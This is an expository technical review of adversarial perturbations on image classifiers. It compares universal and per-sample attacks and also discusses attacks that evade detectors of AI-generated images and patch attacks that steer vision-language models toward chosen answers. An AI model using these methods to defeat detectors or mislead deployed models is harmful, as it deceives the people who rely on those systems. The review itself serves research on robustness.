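The universal pattern had a budget of 20 levels, and the study's main text gives no budget for the other two kinds of perturbation. Even so, the best universal pattern at 20 levels leaves at most 14.10% accuracy on the images it was fitted to, so per-sample perturbations with the same budget could lower accuracy by at most another 14.10 points.

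The extra error is probably smaller. Wang and colleagues designed their universal pattern to work on other pathology models too, and it did more damage to the model used for fitting when they left out the hiding and switching-off. The step size was a similar compromise. Each of the 1,800 updates moved a pixel value by about 0.11 levels, so without clipping, a value that always moved in one direction would travel ten times the budget. Larger steps strengthened the attack on UNI2-h, but beyond this setting they weakened it on the other models.

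Random noise with the same limit of 20 levels had almost no effect on accuracy, so the size of a perturbation alone does not explain the damage. The universal pattern lowered accuracy by about 20% on patches of six tumour types from a different collection, far less than on the nine tissue classes it was made for.

Wang and colleagues report that their class-wise patterns had little effect on other kinds of tissue, whereas Benz and colleagues had earlier found that class-wise patterns for everyday photographs also disrupted other classes. The tissue patterns may have been more specialised because the classes look so different under a microscope, or because the search overfitted. The published figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

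### What a matched comparison needs

To isolate the effect of sharing a perturbation across images, an experimenter would give the per-sample, class-wise and universal attacks the same images, norm, budget and objective, and run each until more steps stopped helping. On new images, the per-sample attack would fit a new perturbation to each one, while the class-wise and universal perturbations would stay fixed. The remaining difference in error would then combine the effect of sharing with the effect of not fitting the shared perturbations to those images. Testing the shared perturbations on the images they were fitted to as well would separate the two effects.

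To keep poor searches from reversing the order of the three attacks, the experimenter could start each class-wise search from the universal perturbation, start each per-sample search from the perturbation for the image's class, and keep the best perturbation found at each stage. On the images used for fitting, each attack would then cause at least as many errors as the more widely shared one it started from.

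Computing effort is harder to match. Wang and colleagues needed about 13 minutes on one graphics card to make a universal pattern that they could add to any number of patches, whereas a per-sample attack has to start again with each image. Allowing equal effort per image would favour the universal attack on a small set, since it could use the combined effort on a single pattern. But if the total effort were equal, the per-sample attack would have too little for each image in a large set. It is better to let each search finish when measuring how much error fitting to one image can cause.

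### Detectors of AI-generated images

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, came closer to a matched comparison. They attacked detectors that judge whether an image is a photograph or AI-generated. Their data combined ordinary photographs with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 100 for each of ten prompts. The main results concern a detector built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

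Both attacks used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels and could change only a horizontal band covering 22% of the image's height, like a caption on a meme. During the search, Budhkar and colleagues randomly applied resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortion so that the perturbations would survive them. The table gives the results for a band at the bottom of the image.

| Attack | Fakes labelled real | AUC |
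|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 0.996 |
| Universal | 34.5% | 0.923 |
| Per-image | 78.0% | 0.705 |

The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The universal pattern raised the share of fakes the detector missed by 29 percentage points, and per-image perturbations raised it by 72.5 points, two and a half times as much.

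Budhkar and colleagues fitted their "universal" pattern only to fakes, so it is strictly a class-wise pattern. In the four-image example, the universal pattern caused less error than the per-image ones because the two classes needed changes in opposite directions. Here every image has to move from "fake" to "real", so the gap must come from differences among the fakes, overfitting or a weaker search.

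The paper's figures for per-image attacks are inconsistent, however. It gives an accuracy of 88.5%, but a detector that misses 78% of the fakes in a balanced test set can't score above 61%, even if it recognises every photograph. The other two rows are consistent, as both imply that the detector recognised 99.5% of the photographs. The per-image attack may have been scored on different images, or the accuracy may include fakes that the attacker didn't alter.

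Random variation is too small to explain the 43.5-point gap. Budhkar and colleagues resampled their test images 2,000 times for an attack that made the detector miss 35.6% of fakes, close to the rate for the universal pattern, and found a 95% confidence interval of 28.9% to 42.2%. The per-image attack is therefore very likely stronger, but the size of its advantage is not known to a tenth of a point.

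### CLIP and models that answer in words

Research on current vision models has mostly studied the two kinds of attack separately. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, write that per-sample and class-wise perturbations are generally more effective than universal ones because they can exploit weaknesses specific to an image or a class. Their experiments cover only universal attacks, but these already cause enough error to limit how much more a per-sample attack could cause.

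The experiments use models that rank captions for an image and images for a caption. An attack succeeds if the correct match no longer ranks first. The perturbation budget was 12 intensity levels. When the attacker knew the model, the best universal perturbations that changed only the image succeeded in 98% of caption searches on one version of CLIP and 92% on another. The rates on two related models, ALBEF and TCL, were 83% and 94%. Per-sample perturbations could therefore raise the success rate by at most 17 points on ALBEF and 2 points on the first version of CLIP.

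Moving to another model lowered the success rate much more than sharing a pattern across images did. A pattern computed on the second version of CLIP, with the gradient-aggregation method of Liu and colleagues, succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 8% of the time on ALBEF. This matters when comparing figures from different papers. For example, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that PGD, applied to each image separately with access to CLIP's gradients, cut the accuracy of an unprotected CLIP model to below 1% on ImageNet and a dozen other image collections.

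In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested a single universal pattern on nine CLIP models that were not used in the search. With a budget of 12 levels, the pattern removed 63.4% of the models' original accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 75.6% across eight image collections. The difference from the per-image result cannot be attributed solely to sharing one pattern across images, because the universal attack had no access to the models it was attacking. When they computed a pattern on just one CLIP model instead of choosing from 64, the average loss of accuracy fell from 75.6% to 48.4%. Much of the shortfall from the per-image result therefore comes from transfer between models.

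*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) makes a direct comparison on models that give written answers to questions about images. The attacker sees only the model's answer, not its gradients or probabilities. The method divides each image into 49 squares, hides each in turn to see which ones affect the answer most, and then perturbs up to four of the most sensitive squares to make the answer resemble a chosen text, such as "Unknown".

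In the universal version, all images share the same perturbation in the same location. The attacker ranks the squares by their average effect over the whole test set and fits the pattern to that same set, so the results don't depend on how well it generalises to new images. At the same budget, the universal attack needed more queries than the single-image attack, and its answers were further from the chosen text. The paper attributes this to images being sensitive in different places.

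Another of its experiments supports that explanation. The attack scores how similar the model's answer is to the chosen text. For BLIP-2, one of four models tested, the score on a classification task was 0.409 without an attack and 0.862 with a perturbation fitted to each image. When the attacker still fitted the perturbation to each image but took the squares in random order, the score fell to 0.714. Choosing a good location therefore accounted for about a third of the attack's total effect. A universal pattern has to use the same location for every image, as well as the same pixel changes.

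### Measuring the gap by budget

Error rates are a poor measure of the gap between the two attacks once both fool nearly every image. Mummadi and colleagues instead measure the smallest budget at which an attack pushes the error rate past a chosen level. In the four-image example, per-sample perturbations cause two errors once each pixel can change by more than 0.5. To cause two errors, a universal perturbation has to get both images of one class misclassified, which takes changes of more than 1.5, or three times the budget.

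For real networks the ratio can be much larger. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested eight ImageNet classifiers against per-image and universal attacks, including a standard ResNet-50 with a normal accuracy of 76.1%. Per-image PGD with 40 steps reduced its accuracy to 35.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 and to 0.28% at a budget of 1. These budgets are evidently measured in levels, so changing each pixel value by at most one level was enough to make the network wrong on almost every image. The universal patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Liu and colleagues computed for other ImageNet networks could change each value by up to ten levels and still left some images unaffected.

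The same experiments show that comparing attacks without their budgets can be misleading. FG-UAP, one of the universal attacks, reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 1.89%, compared with 35.4% after per-image PGD at the smallest budget. A universal pattern can't beat a well-optimised per-sample attack on the same images with the same budget. PGD succeeded almost completely at one budget level, which suggests that the search worked well, so the difference must come from the budgets.

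Averaging over many attacks doesn't make the comparison more reliable. Çağatan and colleagues report that per-image attacks lowered the accuracy of MoCoV3, one of the classifiers, by about 54% of its original value on average, and universal attacks lowered it by 38%. But the per-image group includes an attack limited to changing a single pixel, which left the ResNet-50 with 73.3% accuracy. So the average depends as much on the choice of attacks as on whether images share a perturbation.

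The ℓ2 measurements of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also suggest that a universal perturbation has to be much larger than one fitted to a single image. Their universal perturbation for CaffeNet was nearly 40 times as long as the typical distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, although that distance is for a typical image, while the universal perturbation was an attack on most images.

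*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses similarly small budgets for per-image attacks on three models that describe images: Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. It optimises each perturbation for 1,000 steps, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.002 to 0.005 of the pixel range, or about 0.5 to 1.3 levels. At the upper end of this range, some attacks degraded the descriptions much more than others. Huang and colleagues' universal pattern, which also had to work on unseen models, had a budget at least nine times as large.

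## How do researchers test whether the pattern alone causes the error?

A perturbed image is a photograph with a pattern added to it. The network labels the photograph correctly and the perturbed image wrongly, so the error depends on the pattern, but it may also depend on that particular photograph. To find out, researchers add the same pattern to other photographs and count the errors, which is called a transfer test. They can also give the network the pattern alone and compare the output with that for the perturbed image.

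### Steps of a transfer test

An experimenter with a trained network and a set of images proceeds as follows:

1. Choose donors that the network labels correctly, and choose the recipients.
2. Compute a per-sample perturbation for each donor, with a fixed norm and budget, and check that it fools the network on that donor.
3. Subtract the original donor from the perturbed one. The difference is the isolated pattern δ.
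4. Add δ to every recipient except the donor itself.
5. Clip any pixel value that is now below 0 or above 255.
6. Record the network's label for each recipient before and after.

Subtraction and clipping can both weaken a pattern. If a donor's pixel value is 250 and the attack would raise it by 10, the perturbed image can only reach 255, so subtracting the original recovers a change of only 5. Lowering a recipient's value of 3 by 10 takes it only to 0. Saving the perturbed donor as an ordinary image file also rounds each value to a whole level. Rounding hardly matters with a budget of 10 levels, but it would erase a perturbation of a quarter of a level, the smallest budget that Çağatan and colleagues used.

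When every image is both a donor and a recipient, the results form a square table with one row per donor and one column per recipient. With 1,000 images, the diagonal holds the 1,000 results of testing each pattern on its own image, and the other 999,000 cells hold the transfers. The average of a row shows how well one pattern works on other images, and the average of a column shows how easily other images' patterns fool the model on one recipient.

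### Baselines

A raw error rate on the recipients is hard to interpret without three other error rates for the same recipients: with no perturbation, with random noise of equal size, and with each recipient's own perturbation. Suppose these are 20%, 24% and 99%, and the error rate with donors' patterns is 36%. Of those 36 points, 20 would occur with no perturbation and another 4 with random noise. The donors' patterns therefore add 12 points beyond noise, which is 16% of the 75 points that the recipients' own perturbations add. The perturbations of Wang and colleagues left accuracy at 95.00% on unseen tissue patches, where they had about 2% of their full effect by a similar calculation that ignores noise.

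It is easy to forget to test the recipient images with their own perturbations as a baseline. Without that baseline, a low transfer rate could simply mean that errors are hard to cause on those images at that perturbation budget.

Matching the noise to the pattern's size also takes care. Wang and colleagues drew each noise value uniformly at random from −20 to 20, but many values in their universal pattern were exactly −20 or 20, as is usual for patterns made with PGD. Both satisfy the same ℓ∞ limit, but a pattern with every value at the limit has an ℓ2 norm about 1.7 times that of uniform noise. Choosing −20 or 20 at random for each noise value would match such a pattern in both norms. This correction probably would not change their conclusion, because the noise had little effect compared with the universal pattern.

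Recording the logits is also useful, because counting changed labels can miss an effect. In the four-image example of the previous section, the pattern made for the image with score +1 lowers every image's score by exactly 2. Its transfer rate is still zero, because none of the other three images has a score between 0 and 2.

### The claim that direction matters most

The idea that per-sample perturbations work on other images is older than universal perturbations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that a perturbation's direction matters more than the image it is added to, and concluded that perturbations "generalize across different clean examples".

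The argument starts from a linear model, which computes a score w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each pixel value. Adding a pattern η changes the score by w·η, which does not depend on the image x. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the most damaging pattern moves every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If an image has n values and the weights have an average size of m, the score changes by εmn, which can be large even when ε is tiny.

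Random noise is a weak baseline because its positive and negative contributions to the score tend to cancel. For an MNIST digit, with 784 values and weights of equal size m, random changes of ±ε typically shift the score by about 28εm, compared with 784εm for the best pattern.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of digits before the attack and 99% after it, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack adds the same pattern to every three, so transferring the pattern from one three to another would almost always work. Transferring it to a seven would almost never work, because the two classes need opposite changes. Experimenters therefore have to report which classes the donors and recipients come from. This also matters for real networks, since class-wise patterns affected other classes in the experiments of Benz and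 colleagues but hardly did so in the tissue study.

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss replaces the weights in this argument, and it varies from image to image. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" takes a single step of size ε along the sign of that gradient. We can use the gradients of two images to estimate how a pattern made for one, the donor, affects the other, the recipient. Let A be the share of the recipient's gradient, measured by the total absolute size of its entries, that lies on pixel values where the donor's gradient has the same sign. To a first approximation, the donor's pattern raises the recipient's loss by 2A − 1 times as much as the recipient's own pattern would. If A is 60%, the donor's pattern has 20% of the full effect. If the signs are unrelated, A is about 50% and the donor's pattern has almost no effect.

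So the claim holds for a deep network only to the extent that different images have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues supported it by moving a single MNIST image along its own perturbation direction and finding that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This is good evidence that adversarial examples don't occur only in tiny isolated pockets, but it doesn't show whether one image's direction works for another.

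### One donor on CaffeNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues carried out a transfer test in the paper that introduced universal perturbations. They compared six patterns on the ImageNet validation images, using CaffeNet:

- their universal perturbation;
- a perturbation that DeepFool computed for one randomly picked image;
- a perturbation that the fast gradient sign method computed for one randomly picked image;
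- the sum of the per-sample perturbations for all the images in their fitting set;
- a random vector;
- the average of the images.

They scaled each pattern to a chosen ℓ2 norm and plotted the fooling rate for norms up to 10,000. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation had a fooling rate of 85%, and random vectors had a rate of 10%. The paper doesn't give exact rates for the other patterns at that norm, but describes them as much smaller than 85%. A conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compares the same six patterns at equal norm, and the five non-universal patterns had fooling rates between 2% and 45%.

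The single-image patterns therefore fooled at most about half as many images as the universal one. Still, at least one of the two must have fooled a third of the images or more, well above the level of random noise. Three of the five rates on the poster are 34% or higher, and random vectors can't account for any of these.

Stretching a typical DeepFool perturbation to a norm of 2,000 makes it nearly 40 times as long as it needs to be to fool its own image. The comparison therefore measures how well the donor's direction works on other images when the pattern is large, and doesn't test whether the perturbation would fool them at its original length. The rescaling is less drastic for the fast gradient sign pattern, which changes every value by the same amount. At this norm, that amount is about 5 levels, an ordinary size for an attack.

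The sum of per-sample perturbations serves as a control. Like the universal algorithm, it combines perturbations computed for individual images, but it adds them without checking which images the running total already fools. The universal pattern fools far more images than the sum, which shows that this checking and the repeated projection together contribute a good deal.

An experimenter can also compare the perturbation sizes needed to reach the same fooling rate, rather than the fooling rates at one size. Radji (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, repeated part of the experiment as a student project with a smaller network, VGG-11, and photographs from 20 classes. The universal pattern fooled 40% of the validation images at a norm of 2,000, while a random vector needed a norm of 10,000 to do the same. But Radji had fitted the pattern to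 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 validation images, and it fooled 56% of those 1,000. If the 40% covers the whole set, the rate on the other 4,000 images was about 36%. Testing a perturbation on the image it was made for would inflate a transfer rate in the same way.

### Every image as a donor

A test with one randomly picked donor can't show how much donors differ. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* reports a fuller test that uses every image in an ImageNet-style collection as a donor. Each donor's perturbation is targeted, and the donor's score is the number of other images that the network, DenseNet-121, assigns to the target class once the perturbation is added.

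The experiment computes the perturbations with two methods, I-FGSM and DTMI. I-FGSM is essentially PGD started from zero. DTMI randomly resizes and pads the donor at each step, smooths the gradient, and carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. For every donor, the DTMI perturbation reached the target on more recipients than the I-FGSM one. The paper attributes this to the random resizing and padding, which forces the pattern to work on many versions of the donor and also makes it less dependent on the exact image.

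A transfer rate depends partly on the attack that produced the pattern. Many perturbations fool the network on any given donor image, including any universal pattern that works on it. A low transfer rate for plain PGD shows that the perturbations PGD finds depend on the images they were made for, but not that only such perturbations could fool the network on those images.

The paper also compares the recipients' features, the values in a hidden layer of the network, before and after adding the same perturbation. The features became more similar, and more so with DTMI. The comparison includes only recipients on which the attack succeeded, which weakens this evidence. The network had assigned all of them to the same class, so we would expect their features to be more alike.

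### Comparing the logits of image, pattern and sum

A transfer test shows whether a pattern causes errors on other images, but not how the network responds to the pattern itself. To study that response, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, gave a network an image a, a pattern b, and their sum c = a + b as separate inputs. For an ImageNet network, each input produces a vector of 1,000 logits. They measured how closely the vector for the sum resembled each of the other two.

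They use the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is the covariance of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if one list is an increasing linear function of the other, −1 if it is a decreasing linear function, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. A high correlation between b and c means the network responds to the sum much as it responds to the pattern alone.

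They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, adding the two photographs in each pair together. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the other 555 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum a third label, and the two correlations were closer, averaging 0.63 and 0.33 instead of 0.74 and 0.27.

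The table gives VGG-19's results for one photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. The results come from the *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*. Percentages are the probabilities the network gave to its predicted label.

| Added to the photograph | Image and sum | Pattern and sum | Label of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | Lorikeet (99.98%) |
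| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier (6.2%) |
| Universal, target "sea lion" | 0.06 | 0.95 | Sea lion (100%) |
| Per-sample, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | Macaw (50.1%) |
| Per-sample, target "sea lion" | 0.62 | 0.25 | Sea lion (8.4%) |

When researchers add a universal pattern to a photograph, the network's output for the sum resembles its output for the pattern alone, and the photograph has little influence. Zhang and colleagues describe the images as behaving like noise towards the pattern. With a per-sample perturbation, the output for the sum correlates more with the output for the photograph than with the output for the perturbation, even though adding the perturbation changes the label. By this measure, an untargeted per-sample perturbation looks much like random noise, but random noise doesn't change the label.

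The supplement has similar results for a space shuttle on ResNet-152 and a water tower on AlexNet. For the universal patterns, the correlation between pattern and sum ranged from 0.62 to 0.91. For the untargeted per-sample perturbations, it was −0.11 and 0.06. The least clear case was the targeted per-sample perturbation on AlexNet, where the correlation with the sum was 0.42 for the image and 0.37 for the pattern.

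The label can change while the logits stay similar because the label depends only on which logit is highest, whereas the correlation depends on all of them. Suppose four classes have logits of 10, 8, 0 and −2 for the image and 8, 9, 0 and −2 for the sum. The label changes from the first class to the second, but the correlation is still 0.98. Similarly, the untargeted per-sample perturbations changed the label from lorikeet to another parrot, from space shuttle to airliner and from water tower to beacon. The new classes probably had fairly high logits to begin with. Changing the label from lorikeet to "sea lion" requires a larger change in the logits, and the correlation between image and sum dropped to 0.62.

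A weak correlation therefore means that the network's output for the pattern alone does not predict its output for the sum, but the pattern may still have played a large part in the error. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method assumes two independent inputs, and that a per-sample perturbation violates this assumption because the attacker computes it from the image. Their check on photographs doesn't resolve the problem, because it worked when the sum kept one of the two original labels, while the untargeted per-sample perturbations led to a third. The detailed results also cover only a handful of images.

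The method is more useful for explaining when universal patterns fail. A photograph of a pineapple kept its label under both a targeted and an untargeted universal pattern. With the targeted pattern, the correlation with the sum of image and pattern was 0.85 for the pineapple and 0.28 for the pattern. With the untargeted one, the values were 0.96 and −0.11. The pineapple also dominated when Zhang and colleagues added a photograph of a jeep to it. Some recipient images seem to produce such a strong response that few additions can override it, so the choice of images can raise or lower the result of a transfer test even if they all belong to suitable classes.

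Correlations and transfer rates don't show what the network detects in a pattern. Other researchers have studied this by cropping and shifting patterns and by retraining networks on perturbed images.

### Patterns made on blank backgrounds

Giving a network the pattern without a photograph is the same as adding the pattern to an image of zeros, so it tests transfer to only one, very unusual image. The label the network assigns in that test does not necessarily carry over to photographs with the pattern added, as another experiment in the supplement shows.

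Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern to make VGG-19 answer "sea lion", using plain white images instead of photographs. The pattern looked similar to those they had made with photographs, and VGG-19 labelled it "sea lion" on its own. When they added it to ImageNet images, the network labelled only 0.1% of them "sea lion", compared with 72.3% for a pattern made the same way with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

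Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the empty background, which did not push the search toward patterns that can withstand the influence of an image. Their loss function may have added to the problem. It stops falling once the target's logit is 10 above all the others, and a fairly weak pattern could probably reach that lead on a white image, which has no object to raise the logits of other classes.

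The white-background pattern changed VGG-19's label for 37.0% of images, several times the usual rate for random noise, but almost never to "sea lion". The researchers computed a second pattern on backgrounds of random noise, and it had a fooling rate of 33.5%. When VGG-19 received that pattern alone, it labelled it "zebra", perhaps because of its stripes, rather than the target class. On AlexNet, which was not used in the search, the noise-background pattern fooled 76.1% of images and the white-background one 57.1%. Whether a network recognises a pattern alone therefore does not determine how often the pattern causes errors on images.

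A pattern made with only a few photographs could reach its target on other images. With ten ImageNet photographs as backgrounds, a pattern for VGG-16 achieved a targeted success rate of 66.0%. Ten photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, gave only 0.7%, hardly better than a blank background, but a hundred gave 53.1%. These are single results, and the two sets of ten may have differed by chance. The results suggest that the variety of the backgrounds matters as well as their number, which would help explain why a pattern fitted to just one photograph so often fails on the next.

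## What do universal patterns contain that per-sample perturbations lack?

A universal pattern that makes a network classify images as birds contains faint but recognisable pieces of birds, and it still works on many images when shifted sideways. A per-sample perturbation with the same target and budget looks like noise and stops working when shifted more than a few pixels. But a new network learns far more about real images from the noise-like perturbations than from the universal ones. These findings come mainly from Park and colleagues.

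### One attack, two kinds of perturbation

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a subset of ImageNet that groups 60 of the original classes into ten: dog, bird, insect, monkey, car, feline, truck, fruit, fungus and boat. The network labelled 95.7% of clean test images correctly. They used only targeted perturbations, because a targeted perturbation shows which features the network associates with one class. They expect untargeted universal patterns to behave similarly, since these usually push most images towards one common label, but they did not test this.

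The main budget was an ℓ2 norm of 6.0 on pixel values from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-255 scale this is 1,530, equivalent to changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by about 4 levels. The researchers repeated parts of the work with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and on CIFAR-10.

Each per-sample perturbation took ten steps of PGD. Each universal pattern took up to 100 passes of PGD over the data, in batches of 128 or 256 images. With an equal budget, the per-sample perturbations reached their target on every training image, while the universal ones did so on only some.

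### Recognisable pieces of the target class

When Park and colleagues magnified the universal patterns, they could make out the heads of dogs and cats, birds, an insect, mushrooms, and the outlines of cars and trucks. To check whether the network was responding to these shapes or to something else in the patterns, they cut 64 randomly placed patches from a pattern. Each patch was 80 by 80 pixels, about an eighth of the image, and they measured how often it produced the target label on its own. The patches that succeeded most often were the ones that looked most like the target class.

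With an ℓ2 budget, the search puts little strength into parts of the pattern that don't help, so some patches are much weaker than others. Park and colleagues scaled every patch up to the norm of the strongest one. The success rates therefore compare the patches' content rather than their strength, but they don't measure each patch's share of the original effect. Patches from ℓ∞ patterns already had similar norms, so they needed no scaling, and the result was the same.

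The less recognisable parts of the ℓ∞ patterns had little effect alone but made the rest of the pattern more effective. Setting them to zero lowered the pattern's success rate, and so did covering them with copies of the most effective patches.

Park and colleagues judged by eye which patches resembled the target. They did not ask other people to identify the patches, so the link between a patch's appearance and its effect is less precise than the success rates.

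### Moving a pattern sideways

To test whether the patterns depend on position, Park and colleagues computed a per-sample perturbation towards "bird" for each of 256 test images. They shifted each perturbation and added it back to its own image. Pixels that left one edge re-entered at the opposite edge, so the shift removed nothing. They also shifted ten universal patterns and added each to all 256 images.

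When shifted by more than eight pixels, the per-sample perturbations succeeded only 10% of the time, which is chance level with ten equally common classes. The universal patterns still had some success after shifts of various sizes. Each per-sample perturbation was still applied to its own image, so it must have failed because it no longer lined up with that image.

Park and colleagues argue that universality should lead to this tolerance. Let x be an image, δ a universal pattern, and T a shift by a few pixels:

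1. The shifted photograph T(x) is still an ordinary photograph. A universal pattern works on most photographs, so the network should give T(x) + δ the target label.
2. Image networks tend to keep their label when the whole input moves. Moving T(x) + δ back again gives x + T⁻¹(δ), which should therefore get the target label too.
3. T⁻¹(δ) is the same pattern shifted the other way. Since x could be almost any photograph, the shifted pattern is itself universal.

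The argument fails at the first step for a per-sample perturbation, because an attacker fits the perturbation to x and has no reason to expect it to work on T(x). For universal patterns, the argument also applies to any other change, such as mirroring, that turns ordinary photographs into ordinary photographs and doesn't change the network's labels.

Both assumptions hold only approximately, and the losses in fooling rate can be large. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) used the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to make untargeted patterns for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. The patterns fooled the network on 95.5% of images in their original position, but on an average of only 52.6% after random shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. After random rotations of up to 20 degrees, the rate was 16.3%. Blurring may cause part of the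 loss from shifting, since Xu and Singh interpolate between pixels when a shift is not a whole number of pixels.

A fooling rate of 52.6% is still well above the usual rate for random noise, so both studies found some tolerance to shifts. They differ in the algorithm, the network and the use of a target, and any of these could explain why Xu and Singh's patterns were so fragile. When Xu and Singh included random shifts in the search, the average rate after shifting rose to 85.4%. An attacker can therefore build in much more tolerance than a pattern gets from universality alone.

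Shifted content may also explain why the five GoogLeNet patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked alike but were nearly perpendicular as vectors. The angle between two patterns is calculated pixel by pixel, so a finely detailed pattern can be nearly perpendicular to a shifted copy of itself. Park and colleagues also obtained similar-looking patterns from different starting points. When they added a penalty to make the patterns differ in the network's hidden layers, it mostly rearranged the same recognisable pieces. They suspect that such patterns have much more in common than the angles between them indicate.

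### Training a new network on perturbed images

Park and colleagues tested whether a pattern with a visible bird's head contains more information about birds than one that looks like noise. They used a retraining test from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

The test relies on a distinction between robust and non-robust features. A feature here is any number computed from an image, such as a score for how furry its contents look. It is useful if it correlates with the true label. A robust feature still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget, whereas a small perturbation can reverse the correlation of a non-robust one. The test measures how much a network can learn from the features that perturbations change:

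1. Give every training image a new label, chosen at random.
2. Perturb each image, within a small budget, until an existing network assigns it the new label.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on clean test images with their true labels.

Most of the training images look mislabelled to a person. Yet Ilyas and colleagues' new network reached an accuracy on clean images of 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for a subset of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% when training on the original data. If the perturbations exploited only peculiarities of the existing network, the new one would have done no better than guessing.

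A two-class example shows how this is possible. Suppose feature f₁ is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, feature f₂ is +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. Then only f₁ is robust. The table shows the values of both features after an attack towards the new label.

| Photograph | New label | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | +1.1 | +0.15 |
| Cat | Dog | −0.9 | +0.05 |
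| Dog | Cat | +0.9 | −0.05 |
| Cat | Cat | −1.1 | −0.15 |

The sign of f₂ matches the new label in every row, while the sign of f₁ matches it in only half of them. A network trained on these images would learn to use f₂, which also separates clean dogs from clean cats.

Park and colleagues repeated the test, using universal patterns in step 2. Each batch of images shared one pattern, because generating a new one for every image would have required too much computation. They kept only the images on which the pattern reached its target, cut the per-sample training set to the same size, and made sure the original labels did not predict the new ones. For each kind of perturbation, they tried several training settings and reported the best result. Guessing would give 10% in every row.

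| Data and budget | Per-sample | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet subset, ℓ2 = 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet subset, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The gap is large for both norms and both datasets. Park and colleagues conclude that universal patterns use non-robust features, but that these contain a much weaker signal for classifying real images.

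The new network may have memorised the universal patterns. When many training images share a pattern, a network can predict their labels correctly by recognising that pattern, without learning anything about birds in general. Park and colleagues used more patterns, and more varied ones, but accuracy rose only slightly. This makes memorisation less likely to be the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because independently computed patterns for the same target look so similar that adding more of them may add little variety.

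The accuracies also depend on how the new network is trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that networks trained by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, could hardly use non-robust features, while robust features worked almost as well as natural images. The 74.5% accuracy therefore measures what is useful to a network under ordinary training with labels, and may not carry over to other kinds of training. It also doesn't describe every per-sample perturbation, since Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that give a new network no useful signal.

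### Checking for leaked robust features

A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly. In the table of dogs and cats, f₁ averages +0.1 over the images labelled "dog" and −0.1 over those labelled "cat". A network could learn from this small difference, and the test would then overstate how much accuracy comes from non-robust features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect in the data of Ilyas and colleagues. He trained a linear classifier on their perturbed CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images, so some robust information had leaked into the data. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, because features from a deep network might have revealed more.

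Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version of their test that guards against leakage. They chose each new label by a fixed rule based on the true class, so that, for example, every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat". Only the middle two rows of the table then remain, and f₁ has the wrong sign in both, so a network that relied on f₁ would learn to call clean cats "dogs". Here, Goh's robust features gave an accuracy of 6.8%, below chance, while the networks of Ilyas and colleagues still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset.

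The universal patterns need such a check even more, because 23.2% is not far above chance. Park and colleagues ran three checks. The first two used ℓ∞ patterns, which had given 26.5% in the ordinary test.

When every label was shifted to the next class, so that robust features pointed to the wrong class, new networks still reached up to 19.1% accuracy. This is good evidence that universal patterns use some non-robust features, since leakage from robust features would have lowered accuracy.

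They also trained linear classifiers on features from networks pretrained on ordinary images. Features from the attacked network gave 36.9%, those from a second ResNet-18 gave 35.0%, and those from a VGG-16 gave 26.4%. Features from an adversarially trained network, which should be mostly robust, gave 22.3%. Park and colleagues expected this order, but 22.3% is close enough to 26.5% that leakage could account for much of the original result.

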